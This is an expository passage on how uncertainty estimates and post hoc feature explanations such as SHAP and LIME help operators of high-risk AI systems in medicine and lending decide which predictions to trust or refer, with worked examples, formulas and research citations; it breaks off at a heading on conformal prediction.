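# Uncertainty estimates and feature explanations as safeguards in high-risk AI systems

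## Two questions about a prediction: how reliable it is and what drove it

An AI system's predictions can come with uncertainty estimates and post hoc explanations. An uncertainty estimate is a number, or a set of possible answers, that indicates how wrong a particular prediction may be. A post hoc explanation is an account of what led a trained model to its prediction, generated by a separate method. Developers offer both to the people who oversee AI systems, hoping they will act on the good predictions and catch the bad ones.

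The hope matters most for high-risk AI systems, meaning those whose mistakes can seriously damage someone's health, finances or rights. *Four Principles of Explainable Artificial Intelligence* (Phillips, Hahn and colleagues, 2021), a report from the US standards institute NIST, gives medical diagnoses, loan applications and jail sentences as examples of decisions where AI already affects people's lives. The European Union's AI Act sets legal duties for systems in its own high-risk category.

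Suppose a model examines a breast scan and returns a score of 0.9 for cancer. The operator, the person who receives this output, must decide what to do with it. One option is referral, which means sending the scan to a specialist who has the skill and time to examine the case in full. At a clinic, the operator might be a radiographer and the specialist a senior radiologist; at a bank, a loan officer might refer an application to an experienced underwriter. Specialists don't have time for every case, so the operator has to choose which ones to refer.

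An operator may ask whether to rely on a model's score and what in the scan produced it. A good explanation of the score does not necessarily mean that the score is reliable, because the two come from different methods and researchers check them against different things. People easily confuse the two questions, perhaps because a colleague who gives good reasons is usually worth believing.

### Scores and confidence

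The model in this example is a classifier, a program that sorts inputs into categories. Its developers train it on past scans with known diagnoses, adjusting it until its outputs fit those diagnoses. For a new scan, it gives each category a score between 0 and 1. The scores add up to 1, so a score of 0.9 for cancer leaves 0.1 for no cancer.

The simplest uncertainty estimate, the confidence score, comes directly from this output. It is the probability that the model gives to its predicted answer, which is 0.9 for the scan above. A scan with only a 0.1 probability of cancer also has a confidence score of 0.9, because the predicted answer is "no cancer". An operator would be wrong to read the 0.1 as a sign of doubt. The model is least certain about scans with a probability of cancer near 0.5.

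A confidence score of 0.9 suggests that about 90 in 100 such predictions will be right, but training does not guarantee this. The agreement between stated confidence and the observed share of correct predictions is called calibration, and it has to be tested. Still, a confidence score has one advantage over the accuracy figure usually used to advertise a medical model, because it applies to a single case. A model that is right 95 percent of the time is wrong about one patient in twenty, and the 95 percent is the same for all twenty. Hüllermeier and Waegeman (2019), in *Aleatoric and Epistemic Uncertainty in Machine Learning*, a standard introduction to the subject, point out that a patient wants to know how reliable a result is in her particular case. Detavernier (2025), in *Robustness and uncertainty*, starts from the same idea and adds that, besides estimating how uncertain a prediction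 is, one can measure how much uncertainty it could withstand before it changed.

The number can also be misleading. Hüllermeier and Waegeman reproduce two photographs that an image classifier wrongly labeled "typewriter keyboard" and "stone wall", with roughly 83 and 88 percent confidence. A wrong prediction with low stated uncertainty, or confident error, is the worst case for any safeguard that depends on stated uncertainty, because the number gives people no reason to check the prediction.

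### What an explanation adds

A feature attribution, a common kind of post hoc explanation, gives each input feature a number for its contribution to one prediction. *Why Should I Trust You?* (Ribeiro, Singh and Guestrin, 2016), which introduced the widely used method LIME, gives the example of a patient whom a model classifies as having flu. The explanation is a short list of weighted symptoms, in which sneezing and headache count towards flu and the absence of fatigue counts against it. For a scan, the equivalent is an overlay that colours the regions that raised the score.

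Some models, such as short decision trees, need no added explanation because a person can follow them from top to bottom and see how they reached an answer. Post hoc methods explain models that nobody can read this way. Lipton (2016), in *The Mythos of Model Interpretability*, sums up their purpose in a question, "what else can the model tell me?", and notes that such explanations often leave the model's actual workings unclear while still being useful.

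A laboratory test on the patient would show whether the flu prediction was right, but not whether the headache contributed to the prediction. Checking that requires examining the model, for instance by deleting the headache from the record and seeing whether the output changes. *Reliability, Faithfulness, and the Limits of Post-hoc Explanations of Opaque Scientific Models* (2026) uses "reliability" for the match between predictions and outcomes, and "faithfulness" for the match between an explanation and the model. Phillips and colleagues draw the same line between decision accuracy and explanation accuracy, and observe that a system can have either without the other.

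A faithful explanation can accompany a wrong prediction. Suppose the overlay on the breast scan highlights a dense patch that really did push the score up to 0.9, but the patch is a harmless cyst. The overlay correctly shows where the score came from, but it doesn't help an operator who cannot tell a cyst from a tumour decide whether to believe the score. Zhang, Liu and Hußmann (2021), in *Forward Reasoning Decision Support*, use "output uncertainty" for doubt about whether a system's output is right in a particular case. They argue that opacity is a separate problem, because users might not care how opaque a system was if they could be certain of its outputs, and a fully transparent system could still leave them uncertain.

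Explanations can still warn an operator who knows enough to find the reasons odd. Ribeiro and colleagues mention a data set in which the patient's ID number correlated heavily with the correct answer. A model can do well in testing by exploiting such a number, and an explanation that lists it reveals this. Lipton describes a subtler case, in which a model predicted a lower risk of death from pneumonia for patients who also had asthma. This was true in the hospital records, because asthmatic patients had received more aggressive treatment. A confidence score would probably not have exposed the problem, since the pattern was real and the training data supported it, but a doctor who saw asthma among the reasons for a low risk would have objected.

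### How the two came to be compared

Some influential work in 2016 proposed explanations as the answer to both of the operator's questions. Ribeiro and colleagues offered them as the solution to what they called the problem of "trusting a prediction". They argued that a doctor who sees the reasons for a prediction can use prior knowledge to accept or reject them. In August of that year DARPA, the US defence research agency, presented a new programme on explainable AI to prospective contractors. The slides by Gunning (2016), *Explainable Artificial Intelligence (XAI)*, list questions that the user of an opaque system would want to ask it, including "Why did you do that?" and "When can I trust you?". DARPA planned for explainable models with a good interface to answer both.

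Lipton, writing in the same year, was less sure what trust meant. If trust is only confidence that a model will perform well, a demonstrably accurate model is trustworthy and interpretability adds nothing. But a person handing over control might also care *which* cases the model gets right. If it tends to fail on cases that people find easy, human supervision always has some benefit. This concern is close to the operator's problem of choosing which cases to refer.

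The idea that a classifier might decline to answer is old; Hüllermeier and Waegeman cite work on it from 1970. Bhatt, Antorán and colleagues (2020) later argued that a system's stakeholders should be given uncertainty estimates as a form of transparency that complements explanations. Their paper, *Uncertainty as a Form of Transparency*, is a review by fifteen researchers that appeared at a conference on AI and ethics in 2021. In their view, research on algorithmic transparency, the effort to expose a system's properties to its stakeholders, had concentrated on explainability. They argued that understanding a model's behaviour might not be enough to judge whether the model was wrong or lacked the knowledge for the task. Their running example is a breast cancer model whose audiences are doctors, patients, and a board that reviews doctors' decisions across hospitals. When the model's uncertainty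 passes some threshold, the system declines to predict and asks a doctor instead.

Bhatt and colleagues claimed these benefits only for estimates that are well calibrated and well communicated, and they described how even a sound estimate could backfire. If a model gave 95 percent intervals for the stage of a patient's cancer, many healthy patients might have intervals that included early disease, and doctors who saw this repeatedly might start overriding the model every time. They also acknowledged that machine learning researchers had only just begun to study how uncertainty estimates affect people's decisions.

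Since then the terms have overlapped, and their definitions remain unsettled. Phillips and colleagues treat uncertainty as part of explainability. Their principle of "knowledge limits" requires that an explainable system operate only under the conditions it was designed for, and only when it reaches sufficient confidence. A bird classifier that receives a picture of an apple should report that it found no bird, and one that receives a blurred bird should report that the image is too poor to identify the species. Under this definition, an explainable system must give such warnings, so explainability can't be contrasted with uncertainty estimates. Post hoc explanations of single predictions, which are what most operators would see, are still distinct from those estimates.

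Methods for answering these two questions have remained separate. Sokol, Thies and Hüllermeier (2025), in *Uncertainty Quantification as a Principled Foundation for Explainable Artificial Intelligence*, find that explanation methods largely ignore any uncertainty estimate a model provides and work from its final label, so they can treat a predicted probability of 0.51 the same as one of 0.99. *Prediction certification cannot replace explanation certification* (2026) observes that established methods for handling uncertainty protect predictions but not explanations, so a reliable prediction may still come with a misleading explanation.

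*Position Paper* (Fan, 2025) argues that in medicine, explanation methods show why a model made a prediction but not the confidence or risk attached to it, while uncertainty estimates show confidence but not the reasons. On this view, an uncertainty estimate supplies a warning that an explanation does not. This description of the two outputs is hard to dispute, since a list of weighted symptoms includes no figure for the chance of error. The claim about safety is much less certain. In the asthma case, an explanation gave a warning when a confidence score would probably have stayed high, and an uncertainty estimate works as a warning only if uncertainty tends to be high when the model is wrong.

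### What an operator can do with a warning

A warning is most useful when someone can act on it, and the right action depends partly on where the uncertainty comes from. Hüllermeier and Waegeman compare two guesses. The first is how a fair coin will land, which nobody can predict no matter how many tosses they have watched. The second is whether the Swahili word "kichwa" means head or tail. A person who speaks no Swahili may be just as unsure about this, but can look the word up in a dictionary.

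The coin is an example of aleatoric uncertainty, which remains however much training data there is, because the available inputs do not determine the outcome. For example, two women may have scans that look alike, though only one has an early tumour. Epistemic uncertainty comes from what the model has not learned, and more or better training data could reduce it. Bhatt and colleagues give the example of breast cancer, which is more common in older patients, so a training set may contain too few young patients for the model to make confident predictions about that group. A plain confidence score does not distinguish the two types of uncertainty. It may be near 0.5 because the scan would be ambiguous to anyone, or because the model has seen very few patients like this one.

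The boundary between aleatoric and epistemic uncertainty is not fixed. Hüllermeier and Waegeman show that groups which overlap on one measurement can be told apart with a second, so uncertainty that was aleatoric for a model with only the scan may vanish for a model that also has an ultrasound. The word "better" in the definition of epistemic uncertainty also matters, because Young (2026) proves in *Epistemic Uncertainty Is Not the Reducible Kind* that some of this uncertainty never shrinks with more data from the same source, although a single observation from elsewhere can remove it. For example, another ten thousand records from a clinic that treats no young women will not teach a model about young women. *Rethinking Aleatoric and Epistemic Uncertainty* (2024) argues that researchers use the two terms in conflicting ways, and that two categories cannot cover all the concepts people want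 them to express.

The rough distinction is still useful to an operator. If the scan itself is ambiguous, a specialist who only looks at it again may do no better than the model, but they can order another test. If the model's training data included few similar patients, a radiologist who has seen many is the right person to ask.

An uncertainty estimate benefits the patient only after several steps, each of which can fail separately. First, someone computes an estimate for every scan and tests the estimates against cases with known diagnoses, to see whether the model is wrong more often where the estimate is high. The clinic then adopts a referral rule, such as sending every scan with a confidence score under 0.8 to the radiologist. The radiologist has to be right more often on those scans than the model was, which is not guaranteed when the scans are the hard ones and the model's answer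 is already on the screen. People tend to accept a machine's output without enough checking, which researchers call automation bias. Finally, whether fewer cancers go unnoticed and fewer healthy women undergo a biopsy also depends on how many scans the radiologist can read in a day. If the model gives a wrong answer a confidence score of 0.97, the rule leaves the scan with the operator and the radiologist never sees it.

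## What feature explanations show and what they leave out

A referral rule based on confidence will not catch a wrong answer with a score of 0.97. An explanation shown with the score might still help if it gives the operator a reason to doubt the answer. Whether it can do that depends on what explanation methods calculate.

### How SHAP and LIME divide up a score

Game theorists use Shapley values to divide a team's winnings among its players according to what each one adds. *A Unified Approach to Interpreting Model Predictions* (Lundberg and Lee, 2017) applies this idea to predictions. Its method, SHAP, treats the features as the players and the model's score as the winnings.

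Suppose a cancer model uses only two features, a dense patch on the scan and the patient's age. Its average score across a reference group of patients is 0.20. If we fix the patch at one patient's value and let age vary as it does in the group, the average rises to 0.60. If we fix only her age, the average is 0.30, and if we fix both, we get her actual score, 0.90. The patch therefore adds 0.40 if it is fixed first and 0.60 if it is fixed second. SHAP attributes the mean of these, 0.50, to the patch. Age adds 0.10 if it is fixed first and 0.30 if it is fixed second, so its attribution is 0.20.

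With p features, the attribution of feature j is

φⱼ = Σ [ |S|! (p − |S| − 1)! / p! ] × [ v(S ∪ {j}) − v(S) ]

The sum runs over every set S of the other features. v(S) is the average score when the features in S keep the patient's values and the rest vary. The fraction is the share of all orders of the features in which exactly those in S come before j. With thirty features there are over 500 million such sets, so in practice programs estimate the sum from a sample.

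The attributions always satisfy a second equation:

score = φ₀ + φ₁ + φ₂ + … + φₚ

Here φ₀ is the reference average, so the example gives 0.90 = 0.20 + 0.50 + 0.20. Lundberg and Lee call this property "local accuracy", which refers only to agreement with the model's own score. Neither formula includes the correct diagnosis, so the terms still add up to exactly 0.90 if the dense patch is a harmless cyst. An operator learns from the attributions how the model's score splits between patch and age, but the total was already on the screen.

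Developers also have to decide how the missing features should vary. The usual version of SHAP draws them independently of the fixed features, which can create patients who could not exist, such as a pregnant eighty-year-old. Another version preserves the correlations between features, but *Statistical and Structural Approaches to Algorithmic Fairness* (2026) points out that it can give a nonzero attribution to a feature the model never uses.

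LIME, developed by Ribeiro and colleagues, builds a surrogate, a small model that approximates the original one near a single case. The program first splits the case into pieces a person can recognise, such as words or patches of an image. It then makes thousands of variants by deleting pieces at random and runs the original model on each. The surrogate is a linear model fitted to these results, using only a few of the pieces and giving more weight to variants closer to the real case. Its coefficients are the feature attributions.

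The surrogate can fit badly because it is linear, while the original model may be strongly nonlinear near the case. A list of image patches also can't express a property of the whole image, such as a sepia tint. LIME can at least report how closely the surrogate matched the original. Lundberg and Lee proved that LIME's regression returns SHAP values under one weighting of the variants. LIME's standard weighting doesn't produce SHAP values, so its coefficients need not add up to the score.

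Two other common kinds of explanation are saliency maps and counterfactual explanations. A saliency map is the coloured overlay on a scan, and many versions measure how much the score would change if each pixel changed slightly. *When Are Local Post-hoc Explanations Informative?* (Günther, Szabados and colleagues, 2025) defines a counterfactual explanation as the closest case to which the model would give a different answer. For a rejected loan applicant, it might be the same application with £3,000 more income.

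### A patient unlike any in the training data

A correct attribution can leave out what the operator needs. For example, a model might add up weighted features to get the log-odds of cancer, which is the natural logarithm of the ratio of the probability of cancer to the probability of no cancer. Log-odds of 2.2 correspond to a probability of 0.90. One feature is 1 if the patient has a breast implant and 0 if not, and nobody in the training data had one. Training changes each weight in proportion to its feature's value, so the weight on this feature stays at its random starting value, which happens to be 0 in the deployed model.

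Two new patients are identical except that the second has an implant. The deployed model gives both log-odds of 2.2. Lundberg and Lee show that, for a linear model with independent features, each feature's SHAP attribution is its weight times the difference between the patient's value and the average value. The implant feature has a weight of 0 and an average of 0, so its attribution is 0 × (0 − 0) = 0 for the first patient and 0 × (1 − 0) = 0 for the second. The other attributions also match, so the operator sees the same score and explanation for both patients.

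Suppose the developers train five copies of the model from different starting values, and the copies end up differing only in their weight on the implant.

| Weight on the implant | First patient (no implant) | Second patient (implant) |
|---|---|---|
| −2 | 0.90 | 0.55 |
| −1 | 0.90 | 0.77 |
| 0 | 0.90 | 0.90 |
| 1 | 0.90 | 0.96 |
| 2 | 0.90 | 0.985 |

All five copies fit the training data equally well, because the implant weight did not affect the score of any training patient. They agree about the first patient, but their scores for the second range from just above 50% to near certainty. This spread indicates epistemic uncertainty, which records of patients with implants would reduce. The attribution of zero correctly describes the deployed model, but an operator could easily take it to mean that implants are irrelevant to the diagnosis, when the developers have no evidence either way.

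Retraining doesn't always expose such a gap. Developers often add a penalty on large weights, which would pull the idle weight towards 0 in every copy, and then all five would give the second patient about 0.90. *Dangers of Bayesian Model Averaging under Covariate Shift* (2021) analyses a similar case in image recognition, where pixels near the edge of handwritten digits were blank in every training image. A Bayesian neural network, which keeps a distribution of plausible weights, stays as uncertain about those pixels as it was before training, while the single most probable network gives them no weight. When noise reached the blank pixels, that remaining uncertainty made the Bayesian network's averaged predictions much worse. A simpler safeguard for the patient with the implant is a program that compares each record with the range of values in the training data, which would flag her without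 any extra models.

### When attributions mislead about the model

SHAP described the implant model correctly, but that model was linear. Explanations of complex models are harder to make faithful, and harder to check because nobody has a list of the features that matter in a large neural network. Ribeiro and colleagues tested LIME on models simple enough that they knew which features mattered, at most ten per case, and LIME recovered more than 90 percent of them.

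People can also draw the wrong conclusion from a correct attribution. Suppose a model gives high risk scores to patients who are very light or very heavy. For an underweight patient, weight gets a positive attribution because her low weight raises her score relative to the average. Gaining weight would lower her score, but someone could easily take the positive attribution to mean that it would raise her score further.

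*Impossibility Theorems for Feature Attribution* (Bilodeau, Jaques and colleagues, 2022) proves that this problem affects every feature attribution method with two properties. The attributions must add up to the difference between the score and a reference average, and if the model is a sum of separate functions of each feature, each attribution must depend only on that feature's own function. SHAP and Integrated Gradients, a popular method for neural networks, both have these properties. The theorem concerns how a model behaves near a given case, such as whether the score would rise or fall if one feature increased. For any two such behaviors, there are two models that differ in this way near the case but give the feature the same attribution. In the worst case, a person who relies only on the attribution to tell which behavior the model has does no better than someone guessing at random.

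The proof relies on SHAP comparing the patient with a reference group whose values may be very different from hers. One can keep the model's behaviour fixed for inputs close to the patient's and change it for more distant ones until the attribution reaches any chosen value. The theorem doesn't apply to linear models because it requires a model flexible enough to change in one region while staying fixed in another, as most neural networks are.

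The theorem covers the worst case, so Bilodeau and colleagues also tested ordinary trained models. They trained ten neural networks on each of eight standard data sets, five of tables and three of images, and varied one feature at a time to measure its actual effect on the output. SHAP and Integrated Gradients performed close to random guessing in almost every test. LIME and simple gradients sometimes did much better on tables, but every method was near chance on images. The paper also cites a study of cancer trials in which researchers took SHAP values near zero to mean that certain eligibility criteria had no effect on patients' survival, an inference that the theorem does not allow.

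Bilodeau and colleagues recommend testing the model directly by changing a feature many times and recording the output. They calculate that about 20,000 runs would be enough to determine, with over 90 percent sensitivity, whether a reasonably smooth model responds to a ten-pixel watermark. A computer can do this quickly, but only after someone has thought to test for a watermark.

Günther and colleagues have since extended the result and found some of its limits. They count an explanation as informative if it rules out some pattern of predictions on other cases that the score alone had left possible. By this standard, SHAP is uninformative for decision trees of unlimited depth, because such a tree can give almost any predictions for other patients while this patient's SHAP values stay the same. SHAP is informative for trees of limited depth. Similarly, gradients, counterfactuals and other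 popular explanations are uninformative for unrestricted models but informative for sufficiently simple or smooth ones. An explanation has to rule out only one pattern to meet this standard, so the negative results are more significant than the positive ones. *Sum-of-Parts* (2023) shows that simplicity isn't always enough. It proves that attributions to single features cannot capture even some extremely simple functions when the features are correlated, and proposes attributions to groups of features instead.

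Correlation also makes attributions unstable. Caraker, Arnold and Rhoads (2026), in *The Attribution Impossibility*, give the example of a credit model that uses both income and the debt-to-income ratio. If the model is retrained twenty times on the same data with different random seeds, income can rank as the most important feature in about half the runs and the ratio in the other half. The main reason a lender gives a rejected applicant might then depend on the seed.

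Researchers have proved that when features carry overlapping information, no ranking of their importance can be faithful to each model, stable under retraining and complete, meaning that it ranks every pair. Equally good models rank two such features in opposite orders, so a ranking that stays the same after retraining must either contradict some of the models or declare a tie. In a survey of 77 public data sets, 68 percent had unstable rankings. These rankings cover a feature's importance across many cases, so the figure doesn't measure how often one patient's explanation would change.

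Averaging SHAP values over at least 25 retrained models reduces the rate of reversals to below 1 percent, but some features are then reported as tied. The average also covers all of the models, while the operator's score comes from only one. If that model relied on income, a tie between income and the debt ratio describes its decision less faithfully, though it may be a fairer summary of what the data support.

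### Looking for a fault nobody suspects

An operator facing a confident error would benefit most from an explanation that revealed a fault nobody had thought of. Adebayo, Muelly and colleagues (2022), in *Post hoc Explanations may be Ineffective for Detecting Unknown Spurious Correlation*, tested whether explanations can do this by deliberately building faults into models. Each faulty model relied on a spurious feature, which is one that goes with the right answer in the training data but has no real connection to it. For a model that sorted hand X-rays by bone age, the researchers added a hospital tag to every image from the youngest group. In other versions they added stripes or blurred the background, and they repeated the work with knee X-rays and photographs of dogs. To confirm that each faulty model relied on the added feature, they required that inserting it into other images switch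 the prediction more than 85 percent of the time.

Saliency maps picked out the tag when the researchers knew what to look for and examined images that contained it. The maps were much worse at revealing the blur. They also highlighted the tag for sound models that did not use it.

The harder test used images without the tag, which someone unaware of the problem might inspect. For three of the four saliency methods, the maps from faulty and sound models looked only weakly similar, scoring about 0.3 to 0.4 on a scale where 1 means identical, so the fault did affect the maps. But a hospital that has only the faulty model cannot make this comparison, and a single map does not identify a missing tag as the problem. In a blinded study with 200 people, participants who were not warned about the added features did not conclusively reject the faulty models with any of the explanation methods.

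*Explainer Divergence Scores (EDS)* (2022) replies more hopefully in its subtitle that some explanations "may be effective" for finding unknown spurious features. It proposes a score for comparing very different explanation methods on this task. The two papers are easier to reconcile than their titles suggest, because explanations can contain information about a fault that a person looking at them would not notice.

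### The charge of rationalisation

Some critics object in principle to post hoc explanations, which they regard as rationalisations, plausible accounts that a second program produces after the first has reached its answer. *In defence of post-hoc explanations in medical AI* (Hatherley, Munch and Bjerring, 2025) sets out this case before replying to it. Babic and colleagues wrote in *Science* in 2021 that such explanations were "fool's gold" and gave doctors only "ersatz" understanding. The computer scientist Cynthia Rudin had argued in 2019 that a completely faithful explanation would be identical to the model, making the model unnecessary. Ghassemi and colleagues added that knowing how a model arrived at an output doesn't show that the output is true. Critics could also cite an earlier experiment by Adebayo and others, in which some methods produced reassuring explanations even for untrained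 models.

*Beyond Explainable AI (XAI)* (Afroogh, Ahmed et al., 2026), a position paper by more than forty researchers, turns Rudin's point into a dilemma. If an explanation matches the model completely, the model was never a black box. Otherwise, the explanation is unfaithful, or nobody knows whether it is faithful. The paper argues that researchers should focus on verification, in which qualified experts test predictions against established knowledge and real outcomes.

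Rudin's argument is convincing against a surrogate meant to reproduce an entire model, but less so against an explanation of one case. In the implant example, every attribution was exactly right for both patients, although the list was far from a full copy of the model. Günther and colleagues raise a more serious difficulty by showing that an exactly correct attribution for one patient may imply nothing about how a complex model treats the next.

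Hatherley and colleagues argue that post hoc explanations can be useful even though they only approximate what the model does. Doctors' explanations of their own judgments often fail to match the mental process that produced them, yet patients and colleagues rely on them. Scientists learn from idealised models that they know to be false. Hatherley and colleagues judge explanations by whether they give people functional understanding, which includes being able to predict how the output would change if the inputs changed. They cite an experiment in which explanations helped people make such predictions, and another in which radiologists found lung lesions more accurately with saliency maps. They concede that explanations can encourage too much reliance on a model, but point out that human explanations carry a similar risk and that there are ways to reduce it.

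The defence depends on being able to predict how outputs change, and Bilodeau and colleagues found that SHAP often fails to provide that ability. The defence therefore can't hold for all explanations. It is plausible for a fairly simple model and a method that someone has tested on such predictions, but weak for SHAP values from a large image network. The comparison with doctors also overlooks that a colleague can ask a doctor follow-up questions and may know how often she has been right before.

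In *Living with Uncertainty*, Peters defends explanations of AI used in science and accepts the term "rationalisations" for them, but only in the sense of after-the-fact accounts that best fit the evidence. Developers can test whether such an account identifies the features that drive the output, for instance by masking those features and seeing whether performance drops, or by checking whether several methods agree. Peters compares the result to a neuroradiologist who supports a diagnosis of Alzheimer's by pointing to plaques on a brain scan and citing her training on thousands of scans and her record of accurate diagnoses. The example is persuasive, but only the plaques correspond to a feature attribution. Her training and record are evidence of reliability, which an AI system's developers would have to supply separately.

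### What explanations add to an uncertainty estimate

As in the asthma case, an explanation can expose a bad reason behind a confident prediction when comparing retrained copies of the model may not. In the implant example, the copies disagreed because the training data contained no information about implants. But if every X-ray from young patients carries a hospital tag, the data strongly support using the tag to make predictions, so the copies will probably all learn to use it and agree with one another. Their agreement gives no warning, but a saliency map may show the tag. In *Beyond Explainability*, Hackstadt describes a commercial sepsis-prediction model that relied on signs that doctors already suspected sepsis, such as an order for a diagnostic test. A list of attributions with the test order at the top could have exposed this circularity.

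The same strength makes explanations useful for debugging. Ribeiro and colleagues trained a classifier to tell posts about Christianity from posts about atheism, and it was right 94 percent of the time on test posts from the same collection. LIME's explanations showed that it relied on words such as "Posting" and "Host" from the message headers. "Posting" appeared in 22 percent of the training examples, and 99 percent of those were about atheism. On a new set of web pages, the classifier was right only 57 percent of the time. A version without many of these words scored lower on the original test, at 89 percent, but reached 69 percent on the web pages. Anyone choosing between the two by their original test scores would have picked the one that did worse on the web pages. Its confidence scores might also have looked sound if checked on the original test posts, where the headers were as helpful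 as they had been in training.

People with no training in machine learning could make such repairs. Paid participants spent about eleven minutes in total, over three rounds, marking irrelevant words in the explanations, and the resulting classifiers did better on the web pages. Their success fits the findings of Adebayo and colleagues, because anyone can see that "Posting" has nothing to do with religion. Even Afroogh and colleagues, who want to end attempts to explain black boxes, accept that the tools are useful for debugging.

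An explanation can also give the person affected by a decision something to dispute. An applicant who learns that a bank's model rejected her mainly because of a missed payment can show that she made the payment. A confidence score of 0.9 doesn't identify anything she could dispute. *Counterfactual Explanations and the Scope of Contestability* (2026) defines contestability as providing information that a person can use as grounds for demanding that a decision be revoked. It differs from recourse, which is advice on how to get a better result next time. Learning that £3,000 more income would have secured the loan helps with the next application, but doesn't show that the refusal was a mistake.

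For that reason, *Explainable AI Isn't Enough! Rethinking Algorithmic Contestability* (2026) concludes that counterfactual explanations and LIME are of limited value for contesting decisions. *Record Sufficiency* (2026) distinguishes an explanation, which describes how a decision came about, from a justification, which gives reasons for finding it acceptable. An applicant may know that her postcode lowered her score and still need to know which rule allowed the bank to use it. In an example from *Beyond Explanation* (2026), a lender turns down an applicant for "insufficient credit history". That explanation doesn't let her check whether the assessment was accurate or compare her treatment with that of similar applicants. To challenge the refusal, she would also need access to the evidence, a clear standard to judge it by, and someone with the power to reverse the decision.

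## How a model's uncertainty is estimated

Explanations do not show how likely a score is to be wrong. Some methods estimate this from the model's output alone, some compare that output with the outputs of other models trained for the same task, and some compare the new case with past cases.

### One model, one run

The confidence score costs nothing, because the classifier produces it anyway. Entropy comes from the same output but uses the probability of every category instead of only the largest:

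H(p) = −Σ pₖ log₂ pₖ

The sum runs over the categories and the result is in bits. Entropy is 0 when one category has a probability of 1, and highest when all categories are equally likely. With two categories, the maximum is 1 bit. A scan with a 0.9 probability of cancer has an entropy of 0.47 bits.

With two categories, entropy and the confidence score always rank cases by uncertainty in the same order, so an operator choosing which scans to refer gains nothing from entropy. With more categories, the rankings can differ. Suppose a model gives three diagnoses the probabilities 0.5, 0.5 and 0 for one patient, and 0.5, 0.25 and 0.25 for another. The confidence score is 0.5 for both patients, but the entropy is 1 bit for the first and 1.5 bits for the second, for whom all three diagnoses remain possible.

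Both measures depend on the single set of weights that training happened to produce, so they could not have flagged the patient with the implant.

### Several models, or one model run several times

To build a deep ensemble, developers train the same network several times on the same data, changing only the random starting weights and the order of the training examples. They run each new case through every trained network, use the average output as the prediction and treat the spread of the outputs as a sign of uncertainty. An ensemble of five takes about five times as much computation to train and run as a single model.

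Monte Carlo dropout avoids the extra training that an ensemble requires. Dropout switches off a random share of a network's units at each training step, so that the network does not depend on a few of them. Developers normally turn dropout off when training ends. In Monte Carlo dropout, they leave it on and run each case perhaps thirty times. Different units are off in each run, so the score varies, and the thirty scores are used like the scores from an ensemble's members.

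To get the distribution of weights in a Bayesian neural network, developers start with a prior, which states how plausible each set of weights is before any data. Training turns it into a posterior, which favours weights that fit the data. The prediction is an average over the posterior:

p(y | x) = ∫ p(y | x, θ) p(θ | data) dθ ≈ (1/M) Σ p(y | x, θₘ)

Here θ is a complete set of weights, and θ₁ to θ_M are sets drawn from the posterior. Nobody can compute the posterior of a large network exactly. Variational inference replaces it with a simpler distribution, and the Laplace approximation centres a bell curve on the most probable set of weights. Jiménez, Jürgens and Waegeman (2025), in *Position*, note that both methods often cover only one of the regions of weights that fit the data well, whereas ensemble members with different starting points may end up in several. The choice of prior is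 also rather arbitrary in a large network, because few people have a view on the likely value of any one of its millions of weights.

Many researchers regard ensembles and Monte Carlo dropout as rough approximations of the same Bayesian average. In practice, all three methods give the developer a few predictions for each case.

### Splitting the total in two

With several predictions for one case, it is possible to separate the doubt within each member from the disagreement between them. Lin, Lan and colleagues (2026), in *Uncertainty Quantification for LLM Agents*, give the general equation, which for an ensemble of M members becomes

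H(p̄) = (1/M) Σ H(pₘ) + I

The left side is the entropy of the average prediction p̄, which serves as the total uncertainty. The first term on the right is the average entropy of the members, the usual estimate of aleatoric uncertainty. I is the mutual information, which measures how much someone would learn about the answer by finding out which member to believe. It is used to estimate epistemic uncertainty and is 0 only when all the members give the same prediction.

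Suppose an ensemble of five models examines two breast scans and gives both an average cancer probability of 0.5. For scan A, every model gives 0.5. For scan B, the models give 0.05, 0.05, 0.5, 0.95 and 0.95.

| | Scan A | Scan B |
|---|---|---|
| Entropy of the average (total) | 1 bit | 1 bit |
| Average entropy of the members (aleatoric) | 1 bit | 0.43 bits |
| Mutual information (epistemic) | 0 bits | 0.57 bits |

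A prediction of 0.5 has an entropy of 1 bit, so the members' average for scan A is also 1 bit and none of the uncertainty comes from disagreement. For scan B, each prediction of 0.05 or 0.95 has an entropy of 0.29 bits. The average across all members, including the one at 0.5, is 0.43 bits, and the other 0.57 bits come from disagreement.

An operator who sees only the average gets 0.5 for both scans. The split suggests a further test for scan A, such as an ultrasound or a biopsy, because all five members score the image near 0.5. For scan B, four of the members give scores near 0 or 1 but disagree on which. The training data apparently did not determine how to read such a scan, so the operator might ask a radiologist who has seen many like it. Lin and colleagues draw a similar distinction for language models, which should ask a clarifying question when a request is ambiguous but, when a fact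 is missing, look it up or hand the task over.

When the prediction is a number, variance replaces entropy. Suppose three models predict that a patient will stay in hospital for 4, 5 and 6 days, each with a predicted variance of 1. The aleatoric estimate is the average of the predicted variances, which is 1. The epistemic estimate is the variance of 4, 5 and 6, which is about 0.67.

### Distance from the training data

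Other methods measure how far a new case is from the cases in the training data. *Decoding Uncertainty Quantification for Oncology* (van Daalen, Sasidharan and colleagues, 2026) describes a model built at a hospital in Vellore, India, to sort thymic tumours, which are rare, into low and high risk. The researchers had scans from 132 patients over more than ten years and trained the model on 100 of them. The radiologists wanted to know how sure they could be about a new patient when the data set couldn't grow.

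The model uses two features of the tumour, its roundness and a measure of its brightness on the scan, so each patient is a point on a flat graph. The distance between two patients is the difference in roundness plus the difference in brightness. The uncertainty of a predicted label is then

U = D × (D / A)

D is the distance to the nearest training patient with the label the model predicts, and A is the distance to the nearest one with the other label. Suppose the model predicts high risk for a patient who is 0.2 from the nearest high-risk case and 0.4 from the nearest low-risk case. The prediction's uncertainty is 0.2 × 0.5 = 0.1. If both distances were ten times as large, the uncertainty would be 1.0, which is rightly higher because the patient would resemble nobody in the training data.

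The formula can also fail when a patient is far from every known case. A patient who is 1 from the nearest high-risk case and 10 from the nearest low-risk case also scores 0.1, though she is five times as far from any known patient as the woman in the first example. Van Daalen and colleagues show the same weakness with a case that is far from all the others but clearly nearer to the high-risk group, which their formula wrongly rates as acceptable. They chose the formula because it is simple, and suggest that a measure giving more weight to empty regions could work better.

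For images, developers usually compare the network's internal representations, because comparing raw pixels would reveal little about whether two scans show similar tumours. One method measures the distance from a case's representation to the centre of each category. *Reducing Aleatoric and Epistemic Uncertainty through Multi-modal Data Acquisition* (2025) also describes estimates based on a case's nearest neighbours, in which disagreement among the neighbours' labels indicates aleatoric uncertainty and a long distance to all of them indicates epistemic uncertainty.

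These methods need only one trained model and one run, plus a stored summary of the training data. They can flag an unusual patient even when every retrained copy of the model would make the same prediction. They can't detect when a model is consistently wrong about patients who resemble those in the training data.

### Conformal prediction sets

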